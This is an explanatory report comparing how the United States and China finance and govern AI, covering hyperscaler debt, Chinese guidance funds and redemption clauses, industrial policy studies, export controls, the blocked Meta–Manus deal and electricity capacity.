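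Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects their AI-related bonds to exceed $305 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Including bonds from chipmakers and data-centre operators, the sector is borrowing more than the British government. Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, cites an earlier Bank estimate of about $450 billion of AI debt in 2026 by the start of October, which must include more than the hyperscalers' bonds.

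The borrowing is large enough to matter in the wider bond market. The Standard's *Fitch warns AI market correction emerging as major global credit risk* reports that US corporate bond issuance rose 26% in the first half of 2026.

Some of the debt does not appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. In a typical arrangement, a separate company owns the data centre and sells bonds to build it. The technology company rents the building, and the rent pays the bondholders. The technology company may still carry much of the risk because it has signed a long lease or guaranteed some of the payments.

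The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026) reports that Meta owns 20% of its $27 billion Hyperion data centre and Blue Owl, an investment firm that specialises in private lending, owns 80%. The project's bonds run for about 24 years, but its chips will need replacing long before then. If demand for computing power falls, someone will still owe money on a building that earns less than its owners expected.

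The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion. Its *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank warned that these financing links make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. It also found that recent swings in AI share prices had so far done little damage elsewhere, and that AI investment had supported global growth.

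The warning suggests two ways the boom could lower growth. The Bank thinks AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which makes borrowing more expensive for households, governments and other businesses. AI projects could then displace investment that would have raised productivity elsewhere. Investors could also lower their expectations of AI revenue and stop lending. In June the BIS compared the AI boom with earlier investment booms that ended in recessions.

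Chinese companies seem less exposed to a debt crisis of this kind. According to ChinaTechNews, they pay for AI mainly with equity and their own funds, and have announced no comparable plans to issue debt. But some depend on spending abroad. InnoLight makes optical modules, which carry data as light between machines in a data centre. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that InnoLight's overseas revenue rose by 210% in the first half of 2026, to 39.6 billion yuan, while its revenue in mainland China rose by 7.7%. Data-centre spending in other countries therefore raises output in China, and a slump in that spending would lower it.

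### The retreat of foreign investors from China

Foreign venture capital helped build China's first internet giants, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. In 2018, deals with at least one foreign investor made up 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value. Leia Wang reports that this share had fallen to about 20% by 2023. These figures count the whole value of each deal, so foreigners' own share of the money was smaller. Dollar funds' share of Chinese venture fundraising also fell, from nearly 14% in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025.

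American restrictions explain only part of the retreat. The foreign share had already fallen for several years before August 2023, when President Joe Biden ordered limits on US investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum-computing companies. Leia Wang attributes the decline to rising tensions between the two countries. The order sped it up, and many international firms split off or shrank their Chinese operations in anticipation of the limits, which took effect in January 2025.

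Beijing's own policies made China less attractive to both Chinese and foreign private investors. New rules in 2018 restricted the wealth-management products that had supplied much of the domestic money. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for anticompetitive behaviour and investigated the ride-hailing company DiDi as it listed its shares in New York. By 2024, venture fundraising in China had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade.

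State investors supplied 82% of the new money that venture funds received that year. The percentage reflects the collapse of private funding as well as the growth of state funding. If the state contributes 40 out of 100 one year and 40 out of 50 in a later year, its share doubles from 40% to 80% without any extra spending. The figure covers venture capital in all industries, so the state's share of AI funding could be higher or lower.

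Private investors who have left are hard to win back without good opportunities to sell their stakes. Venture funds make their profit when a company they have backed goes public or is acquired. Leia Wang considers American listings closed to most Chinese startups, because the United States threatened to delist Chinese companies in a dispute over auditing. But *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 286 Chinese companies trade on American exchanges, 48 of which have listed since January 2024. Hong Kong also had 114 new listings, which raised $37.2 billion. These counts cover every industry, so they do not show whether a Chinese AI startup can list in New York.

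Companies are valued much lower in China than in the United States. At the start of 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, about 27% of Nvidia's value. Low valuations mean that a Chinese company must sell a larger stake to raise a given sum. They also reduce the profit investors can expect from backing a startup.

### Redemption clauses

More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, according to Leia Wang. The clause lets an investor sell its stake back to the company, with interest, if the company misses a target, such as a share listing date, a valuation or a level of revenue. In about two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable for the money.

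In a hypothetical example, a fund pays 100 million yuan for 10% of a startup. The clause sets interest at 8% a year and requires the startup to list within five years. If the startup lists on time at a value of 3 billion yuan, the fund's stake is worth 300 million. If it misses the deadline, the fund can demand 147 million yuan. The fund's stake therefore works like a share when the company succeeds and like a loan when it struggles, with repayment due when the company is least able to make it.

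The clause affects what the founder chooses to work on. An eight-year research project that would make the company worth 5 billion yuan may be a better investment than a simpler product that would make it worth 1 billion yuan in four years. But the research project would miss the deadline, and the founder could lose a home or savings. Some funds have pursued founders' personal assets and put those who could not pay on a national blacklist of debtors.

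Funds can't easily be lenient with a company that misses a target. Guidance from China's Supreme People's Court gives an investor six months after the miss to use its right. A fund that waits may lose that right, and other investors could demand the company's remaining cash first.

Leia Wang describes how pressure on local officials and private managers shortens the time that state funding is supposed to give companies. National funds may have horizons of 15 to 20 years, but they usually pass the money to regional funds and private managers. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move, and private managers have to return money to their own investors. By the time the money reaches a company, investors may expect a return within three to five years.

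Short horizons probably steer startups towards products they can sell soon and away from basic research. That could speed up the use of AI in the economy but leave fewer companies working on the frontier. However, Leia Wang describes incentives and does not measure how many AI companies changed their plans. Research teams inside Alibaba or Tencent have no venture investors to repay, and a startup that many funds want to back can presumably negotiate easier terms.

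### Why the totals for guidance funds differ

Government guidance funds are Chinese state investment funds that buy stakes in chosen industries, usually alongside other investors. Estimates of their size range from about $900 billion to nearly $1.9 trillion, largely because they measure money at different stages. Wei, Ang and Jia added up the funds' targets in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*. Georgetown University's CSET gives both a target and the amount raised, and Leia Wang gives the amount committed. All three rely at least partly on data from Zero2IPO, a Chinese research company. Stanford HAI cites Beraja and co-authors' estimate of the amount invested.

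| Stage | Total | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Target | 10.18 trillion yuan ($1.52 trillion) | By the end of 2021 |
| Target | 12.84 trillion yuan ($1.86 trillion) | By 2022 |
| Raised | 6.51 trillion yuan ($940 billion) | By 2022 |
| Committed | 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.07 trillion) | By the end of 2024 |
| Invested | $912 billion | 2000 to 2023 |

A fund's target is the amount it hopes to raise. Wei and colleagues found that only 26% of guidance funds had reached their targets by 2021, with the largest shortfalls away from the coast. They attribute the shortfalls to a lack of good private partners and promising startups, turnover among local leaders and difficulty judging funds' performance. The $1.52 trillion is therefore a poor measure of Chinese spending. It also accumulates over many years, so comparing it with one year of American research funding exaggerates China's spending further.

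Committed money is what investors have promised, whether or not they have paid it yet. The 7.7 trillion yuan includes funds for public infrastructure. Without those, investors had committed 6.44 trillion yuan, or 62% of the 10.39 trillion target. The 6.51 trillion yuan that CSET describes as raised may also consist of commitments, since the figure comes from the same company. Both totals may count some money twice, because national funds invest in regional funds, which then invest in smaller ones.

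The investment estimate is the hardest to reconcile with the others. At seven yuan to the dollar, $912 billion is about 6.4 trillion yuan, nearly everything the guidance funds had raised by 2022. But Wei and colleagues found that only about a third of the funds had made any investment by 2021. The estimate probably covers a wider group of state funds, since it starts in 2000 and Beijing did not officially introduce guidance funds until 2005. It may also include money from co-investors. CSET warns of this problem in its own work on cross-border deals, where the database lists the size of each round but not what each investor paid.

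Stanford HAI reports that $184 billion of the $912 billion, about a fifth, went to AI companies. Leia Wang puts AI's share at nearly a quarter, perhaps because researchers define the AI industry differently. Statistical studies of state support address whether the money made those companies more productive.

### Adding what deal databases miss

The gap between US and Chinese AI funding is much smaller when state money is included. From 2013 to 2025, private investors put $757.3 billion into American AI companies and $131.8 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of nearly six to one. The ratio falls to about 2.5 to one after adding the $184 billion from Chinese state funds and the $20.4 billion that Stanford HAI estimates for US government AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

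This is only a rough lower estimate of the American lead. The figures cover slightly different periods, and some deals with both state and private investors may be counted in both Chinese figures. A grant or contract is also different from buying a stake in a company.

Counting what large companies spend on their own AI would probably widen the gap again. Alibaba and Tencent fund research that deal databases don't record, but so do Google, Meta and Microsoft. American hyperscalers spend more on data centres alone than the total venture investment in either country. A fair comparison would also need to include the budgets of Chinese cloud companies and state-backed data centres. Even then, spending would overstate useful capacity, because many Chinese data centres have stood idle or run at only 20% to 30% of capacity since 2023, according to Leia Wang.

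Prices also affect the comparison, because a dollar buys more of some things in China. If a Chinese laboratory spends half its budget on staff and half on chips, and staff cost half as much in China while chips cost the same, each $1 it spends buys what would cost an American laboratory $1.50. A 23-to-1 gap in spending would then be about 15 to 1 in real resources. If export controls make advanced chips more expensive in China, the adjustment is smaller.

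Adjusting AI investment for economy-wide prices would exaggerate the effect of China's lower prices. Ostertag (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, puts China's price-adjusted capital investment across all industries in 2024 at $11.9 trillion, compared with $5.1 trillion in the United States. Much of this adjustment reflects low prices for construction and ordinary machinery, but AI companies spend heavily on chips, which China cannot buy cheaply and sometimes cannot legally buy at all.

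## Policy documents and budgets for AI

Plans, laws and budgets show what each government wants companies to do and how much help it has promised, while investment records show the money companies have already received. China works mainly through state investment funds, local subsidies and state-owned customers. The United States gives chipmakers grants, offers tax breaks for investment and makes data centres easier to build. Both countries also limit what their companies may export.

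### China's national plans

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan directed state venture funds, an existing way to finance companies, towards AI, as Singer and Sheehan explain in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025). Governments set up an average of 238 new funds a year from 2013 to 2018. These funds covered more of the country than private investors, who stayed mostly on the coast, so the state could also pay for AI projects inland.

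Provinces and cities then competed to attract AI companies. *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (Sheehan) describes a development zone in Nanjing that put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and offered each firm that moved in 5 million yuan in research subsidies. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, but the plan probably explains little of that jump because it came out only in July 2017.

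The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets out how China's government plans to spread the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are a "penetration rate" of AI devices, agents and applications above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030.

The targets are hard to test because a penetration rate could mean several things. If nine workers in ten own a phone with an AI assistant but one firm in ten uses AI in production, the rate could be 90% or 10%. Sheehan argues that the numbers matter less than the signal they send. Through such a plan, the leadership tells officials, state companies and investors that it will reward work on AI, and they respond with projects of their own. Unlike an American law, the plan does not set out who must do what or how much they may spend.

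Sheehan thinks that this method worked for the "Internet Plus" plan of 2015 and the AI plan of 2017, but concedes that nobody can fully separate the plans' effects from growth already under way. The method may work less well this time. Local governments have lost much of their income from land sales, and investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Fitting AI into a factory is also harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app. But the cities with the most AI companies, such as Beijing and Shenzhen, are in better financial shape than most.

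Ministries have written narrower versions of the plan. The industry ministry's "AI + Manufacturing" plan of January 2026 calls for three to five general-purpose models to be used in manufacturing, along with 1,000 industrial AI agents, 100 datasets and 500 applications. Officials can count these more easily, but meeting all four targets would not necessarily make factories more productive.

China officially released its current five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, in March 2026 (CGTN, *China's 15th Five-Year Plan highlights digital intelligence and human development*, 2026). The plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six times in the previous plan and four in the one before, according to *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group for the US Chamber of Commerce.

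According to China Briefing, China's 15th Five-Year Plan aims to increase total research spending, by companies as well as the state, by more than 7% a year and to raise the core digital industries' share of gross domestic product (GDP) from 10.5% to 12.5%. The research target would raise spending by at least 40% in five years. Research spending was 2.8% of GDP in 2025, according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*.

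The plan also sets a target for labour productivity to grow faster than GDP. This happens whenever the number of workers falls, so China could meet the target without AI. In 2025, GDP grew by 5% and labour productivity by 6.1%, which implies that the number of workers fell by about 1%.

China's state science and technology budget for 2026, which covers every field of science, is nearly 1.3 trillion yuan, up 7.1% from 2025. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* cites an estimate that the Chinese public sector spent $56 billion on AI in 2025. At seven yuan to the dollar, that would be about a third of the whole science budget, so the estimate must include a lot of money from outside that budget, perhaps from state funds and state companies.

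### Chinese state funds and the path of one yuan

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, buys stakes in chipmakers and their suppliers. Its money comes mainly from the finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank. The first phase, in 2014, was worth 138.7 billion yuan and backed companies such as the chipmaker SMIC and the equipment maker NAURA. A second phase of 204 billion yuan followed in 2019 and a third of 344 billion yuan in 2024. The three phases total 686.7 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion.

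Two newer funds support younger companies. In January 2025, days after the United States tightened its chip controls, two ministries set up the National AI Industry Investment Fund, worth 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It invests in early-stage firms across the AI industry, including computing, data, robots and self-driving cars. Leia Wang notes that part of its money comes from the Big Fund's third phase, so adding the two funds together counts that money twice. Less than a year later, the government launched a national venture capital guidance fund of 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), which also covers chips, quantum computing and medicines.

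The guidance fund invests in three regional funds, centred on Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou. These regional funds invest in smaller funds, which private venture firms usually run.

Suppose the national fund puts one yuan into a regional fund and local governments add another. The regional fund passes both yuan to a smaller fund, whose manager raises two more from private investors. The smaller fund then invests all four yuan in a robotics startup.

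Officials and fund managers attach conditions at each stage of the funding. The national fund's managers may insist on approving each deal. Local officials, who want results that help their careers, often require the startup to invest in their area, for instance by opening a factory there. The private manager usually adds a redemption clause, which sets a deadline for repayment.

The example also shows how totals for state funds double-count money. The three funds have one, two and four yuan, which add up to seven, but the startup received four, and only one of those came from the national fund. Beijing hopes that each yuan of the real guidance fund will bring in about ten yuan of regional and private money. Even if it does, the public money has drawn in private money, an effect called crowding in, only if the private investors would not have invested otherwise.

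Boullenois and colleagues also write that strict audits made managers of the older guidance funds afraid of losses, so they often chose large, well-connected or mature firms over the young ones the funds were supposed to help. In December 2025 China's planning agency issued rules that score funds on how well they follow national policy and how much they invest early and for the long term. The rules also restrict where funds can invest, to stop cities from all backing the same industries.

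### State customers, computing and electricity

The Chinese state also supports AI by buying it. In the first half of 2024, government bodies and state-owned companies issued hundreds of tenders, worth more than 1.3 billion yuan, for projects that use large AI models. That was over twice the amount for all of 2023, though still far less than the investment funds. Rules that took effect in January 2026 favour domestic products, including software, in public procurement. They give Chinese developers a protected market, which may help them grow but also lets them keep customers even if their products are worse.

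Under its main national plan for computing, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", China is trying to move heavy computing work to western provinces, where electricity is cheaper. Many local governments wanted data centres regardless of the plan. Developers proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the west, and have since scrapped more than 100. The planning agency now makes it harder for new projects to get approval.

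Beijing is also trying to limit local subsidies more generally. The 2025 budget report proposed a list of incentives that local governments may not offer. After auditors found fraudulent claims, local governments recovered or redirected nearly 6 billion yuan. Even so, local governments are issuing more AI policies. Boullenois and colleagues counted two local policies with AI in the title in 2016, 235 in 2024 and 584 in 2025.

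### American grants, tax relief and permits

The largest American spending programme in this field is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided $52.7 billion for semiconductors, mostly for chip factories and some for research. This is slightly more than the third phase of China's Big Fund. Companies do not repay the act's grants, whereas the Big Fund owns a share of the companies it supports and can profit from them. The act also created a tax credit worth 25% of the cost of a chip factory, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The credit has no fixed budget, so its cost depends on how much companies build.

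The science half of the CHIPS and Science Act mostly authorised much larger research budgets, and an authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later. For 2024 the act authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, but Congress provided about $9.1 billion.

In August 2025 Intel announced that the US government would take a stake of almost 10% in the company for $8.9 billion. About two thirds of the money was chip grants that Intel had already won but not yet received, and the rest came from a programme for secure military chips. The government thus took equity in return for its support, as Chinese funds do, but it promised Intel little or no new money.

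Tax relief reaches far more companies. The tax act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 lets a business deduct the full cost of equipment, including data-centre equipment, in the year it starts using it. A company that spends $100 million on servers and pays the 21% federal tax rate would save $21 million in tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same total at $4.2 million a year, which is worth $18.1 million today at an interest rate of 8%. The immediate deduction therefore gains the company $2.9 million, or about 3% of the cost of the servers.

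The gain from the 2025 act is smaller, because the previous law already let companies deduct part of the cost immediately. A company also needs taxable profits to benefit straight away, so the act does more for Microsoft or Google than for a laboratory that loses money. Unlike a Chinese fund, the act does not require officials to choose which companies to support.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is closer in style to a Chinese plan because it consists mostly of recommendations to government agencies. These include exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, improving the electricity grid, connecting new power plants and investing in AI research. The plan also recommends that the government buy only from developers whose models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias".

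Executive orders have put parts of this programme into effect. On 23 July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and the power plants and factories that supply them. An order of 11 December 2025 aimed to reduce barriers in state law. The Department of Energy had already identified 16 sites with enough energy infrastructure to build data centres quickly. These measures cost the government little, but they could be worth a great deal to a company that can afford a data centre and cannot connect it to the grid.

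### What the export controls prohibit

The United States introduced its current controls on AI chips in October 2022. Companies need a licence from the Commerce Department to sell certain chips and tools to China. Where the department refuses licences by default, this requirement amounts to a ban.

The 2022 rule scored each chip by multiplying the number of operations it could perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 can perform 624 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992. The rule restricted chips that scored at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia's H800, which DeepSeek used for R1, scored far above 4,800 but had a slower connection, so Nvidia could sell it in China.

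In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped its test of connection speed, which brought Nvidia's H800 chip under its export controls, and added a test of a chip's performance relative to its area. In December 2024 it restricted exports of more types of chipmaking equipment and of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips at the speed they need.

The rules cover not only American-made chips but also many foreign products whose makers use American technology. They also require Americans to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips.

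In January 2026 the department began to consider applications for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. In November it tightened the restrictions again, including those on computing power rented abroad.

China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New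 Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

Unlike the American controls, which target what Chinese developers can buy, the Chinese draft concerns what they can release. If Beijing made licences for open-weight models hard to get, foreign firms could lose access to cheap models they now use freely.

### Which Chinese policy tools spread and which went with productivity

Most of what Chinese governments do falls outside the famous funds and plans. In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu (2025) collected 3 million documents issued by central, provincial and local governments from 2000 to 2022, and used large language models to sort them. They classified about 770,000 as industrial policy because they contained specific government measures that favoured or restrained particular industries or activities and aimed to change the economy in the long run. This definition excluded general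 reforms and pandemic relief.

For each document, language models identified the industries it targeted, whether it supported or restrained them, and which of about 20 tools it used. Because language models sometimes invent answers, especially about long texts, Fang and colleagues made them quote the passages behind their answers and checked that those passages appeared in the documents. They also compared several models on the most important tasks and checked some documents by hand.

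Subsidies appear in 41% of the Chinese industrial policy documents, more than any other tool, so a study of subsidies alone would miss more than half of them. About 30% of the documents regulate or restrain an industry instead of supporting it.

The tools that spread fastest were state investment funds, industrial clusters, environmental policy and help for entrepreneurs. Public procurement and state purchases of shares also became more common, while tax incentives, trade protection and rules on market access became less common. Cities, led by the richer ones, generally tried new tools first, and higher levels of government adopted them later. But cities followed higher levels of government in choosing which industries to support, and did so more closely after 2013, which Fang and colleagues identify as the turning point towards central control.

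To see which tools worked, they compared the documents with business registrations and tax records.

| Tool | Entry of new firms | Firms' productivity a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Research and technology adoption | No clear link | Higher, with the strongest link |
| Purchases of shares | No clear link | Higher |
| Subsidies | More | Higher |
| Trade protection | Fewer | Higher |
| Labour policy | More | Lower |
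| Help for entrepreneurs | More | Lower |
| State investment funds | Slightly more | No clear link |
| Public procurement | Fewer | No clear link |

The results suggest that attracting firms is easier than making them productive. Supportive policies as a group were associated with higher productivity, but only for a short time. Investment funds and procurement, which China relies on heavily for AI, had no clear link with productivity. However, a fund that backs long research projects could take more than a year to show results, so this is only weak evidence against the AI funds.

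Fang and colleagues describe these findings as correlations, not effects. Governments tended to support industries where productivity was low and might have recovered anyway. Productivity is also measured from firms' revenue, which subsidies raise directly and trade protection can raise by letting firms charge more. Either could make a firm look more productive even if it works no better than before. The link with research support is harder to explain this way.

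Firms in the first cities to support an industry gained revenue and profit, while firms in cities that imitated them later gained less or even lost money. The later cities were less likely to pick industries that suited them and relied more on simple tools such as subsidies and cheap land. The data cover all industries and end in 2022, but the hundreds of local AI policies since then look a lot like the imitation that Fang and colleagues describe.

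### Announced money and spent money

The main instruments in each country are:

| Country | Instrument | Date | Size or main provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Big Fund | 2014, 2019, 2024 | 138.7, 204 and 344 billion yuan |
| China | AI development plan | 2017 | World leadership in AI by 2030 |
| China | National AI Industry Investment Fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan, partly from the Big Fund |
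| China | AI Plus plan | August 2025 | Penetration above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 |
| China | National venture guidance fund | Late 2025 | 100 billion yuan |
| China | 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | Research spending to grow over 7% a year |
| China | Draft export controls | October 2026 | 23 AI technologies |
| United States | CHIPS and Science Act | 2022 | $52.7 billion for semiconductors, plus a tax credit |
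| United States | Chip export controls | 2022, with later changes | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools |
| United States | Immediate tax deduction | July 2025 | Full cost of equipment in the first year |
| United States | AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Recommendations on permits, energy, research and procurement |
| United States | Stake in Intel | August 2025 | $8.9 billion, mostly from existing chip grants |

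Adding up the amounts for each country would not show which government does more, because the tax measures have no fixed amount and the funds will spend their money over many years.

*Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (Xiang, Yin and Zi, 2026) estimates from China's reports to the World Trade Organization that direct fiscal support for all industries has stayed at around 0.8% of GDP since 2008. At China's 2025 GDP, that would be about 1.1 trillion yuan a year. If the National AI Industry Investment Fund spent its 60 billion yuan evenly over ten years, it would add about 0.5% to that figure. Total subsidies are probably higher, since the estimate depends on what Beijing chose to report.

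Much of the Chinese government's funding for companies goes to industries other than AI. The largest recipients of direct grants among listed Chinese companies in 2024 included carmakers, oil companies, airlines and steelmakers. The average grant to a listed company fell that year for the first time since at least 2016, according to Boullenois and colleagues. Tax and other government revenue was only 15.4% of GDP in 2025, so Beijing may have to take money from older industries to give AI much more.

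Policy documents have some effect on the subsidies companies receive. Fang and colleagues found that subsidies per firm were about 6% higher in industries a city supported, but the increase was only 1.8% when they followed the same firms over time. The difference suggests that much of the extra money went to firms that had recently arrived.

American announcements need the same caution. The White House counts trillions of dollars in foreign investment commitments among the results of its trade deals, including $1.4 trillion from the United Arab Emirates that is meant for AI and other sectors. It also predicts that the 2025 tax act will raise investment by 7% to 10% and add more than one percentage point to annual growth for four years, but this is a government's forecast for its own law and covers the whole economy, not just AI.

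Stated goals can also differ widely from commercial results. In an industry ranking that Boullenois and colleagues cite, only four of the 100 AI application companies with the highest recurring revenue were Chinese, despite years of Chinese plans to spread AI. These four earned 1.2% of the total, partly because Chinese developers had undercut foreign prices by as much as 97%. Low revenue leaves the companies less of their own money to spend on the next generation of models and gives them more reason to depend on the state.

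## Comparative case studies of institutions

The same subsidy can achieve more in one country than in another because their institutions differ. Institutions are the laws, courts, business customs and career paths of officials that determine who can build something, who can stop it and who keeps the profit. Case studies examine single companies, cities or decisions in enough detail to show how institutions affect them. They are much worse at measuring the size of an institution's effect, because the United States and China differ in many ways at once and writers usually choose cases after learning the outcomes.

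Interviews can fill gaps in the statistics when an industry is changing quickly, as Arenal, Armuña and colleagues (2025) argue in *Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited*. After interviewing experts on Chinese AI, they concluded that regional clusters were speeding up its development by competing for talent and capital, mainly in consumer services. Their research predates the chatbot boom, and interviews cannot show how fast the industry would have grown with less competition.

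### The lawyerly society and the engineering state

Dan Wang, a Stanford writer on Chinese technology, calls the United States a "lawyerly society" and China an "engineering state". In Wang's account, American law protects individuals and their inventions but makes it hard to build infrastructure, while the Chinese state builds quickly on a huge scale but leaves individuals, including entrepreneurs, with little protection from it. Wang wants America to become 20% more engineering-minded and China 50% more lawyerly, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Dan Wang on What China and America Can Learn from Each Other*. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Wang cited the trade war as an example, in which Washington relied on tariffs and legal restrictions while Beijing held back rare-earth magnets, about 90% of which come from China.

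Lawyers' share of seats in Congress has fallen over the past century, as Wang acknowledged to UnHerd (2025), so it was higher when the United States built the Hoover Dam than it is now. Wang replies that the lawyers of the 1930s were "dealmaker types" and that legal culture has since changed. He may be right, but this explanation makes his thesis harder to test, because legal culture can't be counted as lawyers can.

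Wang became less confident in China's position during 2026. Dan Wang's *2025 letter*, from January, doubted that the American lead in computing would last, partly because Trump was letting Nvidia sell fairly advanced chips to China. China also had plentiful electricity, many of the world's AI researchers and a state that could push AI into every part of society. By November, in the Freedom Frequency essay, Wang gave several reasons for a change of mind:

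- **Chips.** The gap in computing power was still widening, and Beijing was also restricting purchases of American chips to make Chinese laboratories buy domestic ones. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.
- **Political risk.** The heads of DeepSeek and other laboratories know that the state could turn on them as it did on Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba.
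- **A weak economy.** China's main share index had fallen 12% since the start of the year, while American shares had risen around 10%.

Neither country's political system changed much in those ten months. Wang kept his thesis but reversed his forecast, mostly because of chips and the state of the economy. The contrast between lawyers and engineers therefore helps explain each country's strengths, but it does not predict which strengths will matter most.

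### Property and political risk

Wang credits lawyers with part of America's success in innovation, because entrepreneurs trust them to protect inventions and future wealth. The United States has a dozen companies worth more than $1 trillion, and China has none. This gap is only loose evidence about productivity, because investors give Chinese companies low valuations for several reasons and a monopoly can raise a company's market value.

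American legal protection is also weaker abroad. Chinese laboratories have used distillation, training one model on the answers of another, to keep up with American ones. Chan notes in a Brookings article that Anthropic reported large-scale distillation by three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also reported distillation. Chan thinks it explains only part of China's progress, because the Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations. In growth theory, such copying reduces the reward for being first but keeps more firms close to the frontier.

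The clearest case of political risk in China is the crackdown on technology companies that began with Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma in 2020 and spread to Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and others in 2021. Regulators removed the ride-hailing company DiDi's apps from app stores, and DiDi had to give up its New York listing. The crackdown only partly caused the later collapse of private venture funding, which had begun to lose its main sources of money before 2020.

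The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang interprets the crackdown more favourably, arguing that Beijing used it to push big technology companies towards core technologies such as AI and driverless cars (cited in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Alibaba's later success with its Qwen models is consistent with this, but Alibaba may instead have recovered despite the crackdown. The greatest harm may have come from frightening founders out of starting companies, which case studies cannot capture because there are no companies to follow.

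### The order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that uses Western companies' models to do tasks such as coding and market research. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 developed the early version, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis published by the legal directory Chambers. In spring 2025 the company raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture firm. A few months later it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, explains that the move allowed Manus to avoid American limits on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on taking intellectual property and capital abroad. In December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Press reports put the price between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

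On 27 April 2026, China's planning agency ordered the parties to undo Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus. The agency gave no reasons and did not name Meta in its one-line statement, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Kenneth Zhou (2026) describes the order as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under security rules from 2021.

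Chinese law covers foreign investment made "directly or indirectly". The Chambers analysis infers that officials treated Meta's deal to buy Manus, a Singaporean company, as an indirect investment in a project with Chinese roots. China blocked the deal, and the law allows no appeal. Singapore did not object. One of its ministers said that a technology company's home government decides whether it may relocate, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

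The order may not have cost Manus's owners much. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that the parent company raised more than US$500 million in October from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent. The reported valuation was $4 billion (Deutscher, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, 2026). If that figure includes the new money, the earlier owners' shares are worth about $3.5 billion on paper, well above Meta's price. But they lost a completed sale and now need another way to cash out. The law firm Withers notes that China's securities regulator is also pushing companies to list in Hong Kong directly instead of through offshore entities, which narrows the owners' options.

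The Manus order probably matters more to founders who have not started a company yet. Some may build in China and give up on selling their company to an American buyer. Others may leave before writing any code, so that their company has no Chinese roots. The first response would keep research in China, while the second would move it abroad. We cannot tell from one case which response is more common. The American government also interferes with foreign ownership on security grounds, and the Chambers analysis compares the order with the American review of TikTok.

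### Electricity and local opposition

Electricity is the strongest case for the engineering state. China's generating capacity grew from a third of America's in 2000 to more than two and a half times America's in 2024, according to Wang's 2025 letter. The Freedom Frequency essay reports 39 nuclear plants under construction in China and none in the United States.

So far the extra power has not given China more computing capacity than the United States, because spare electricity is of little use to a company without chips to run on it. It would be much more useful if China obtained better chips, or if American companies ran out of sites with enough power.

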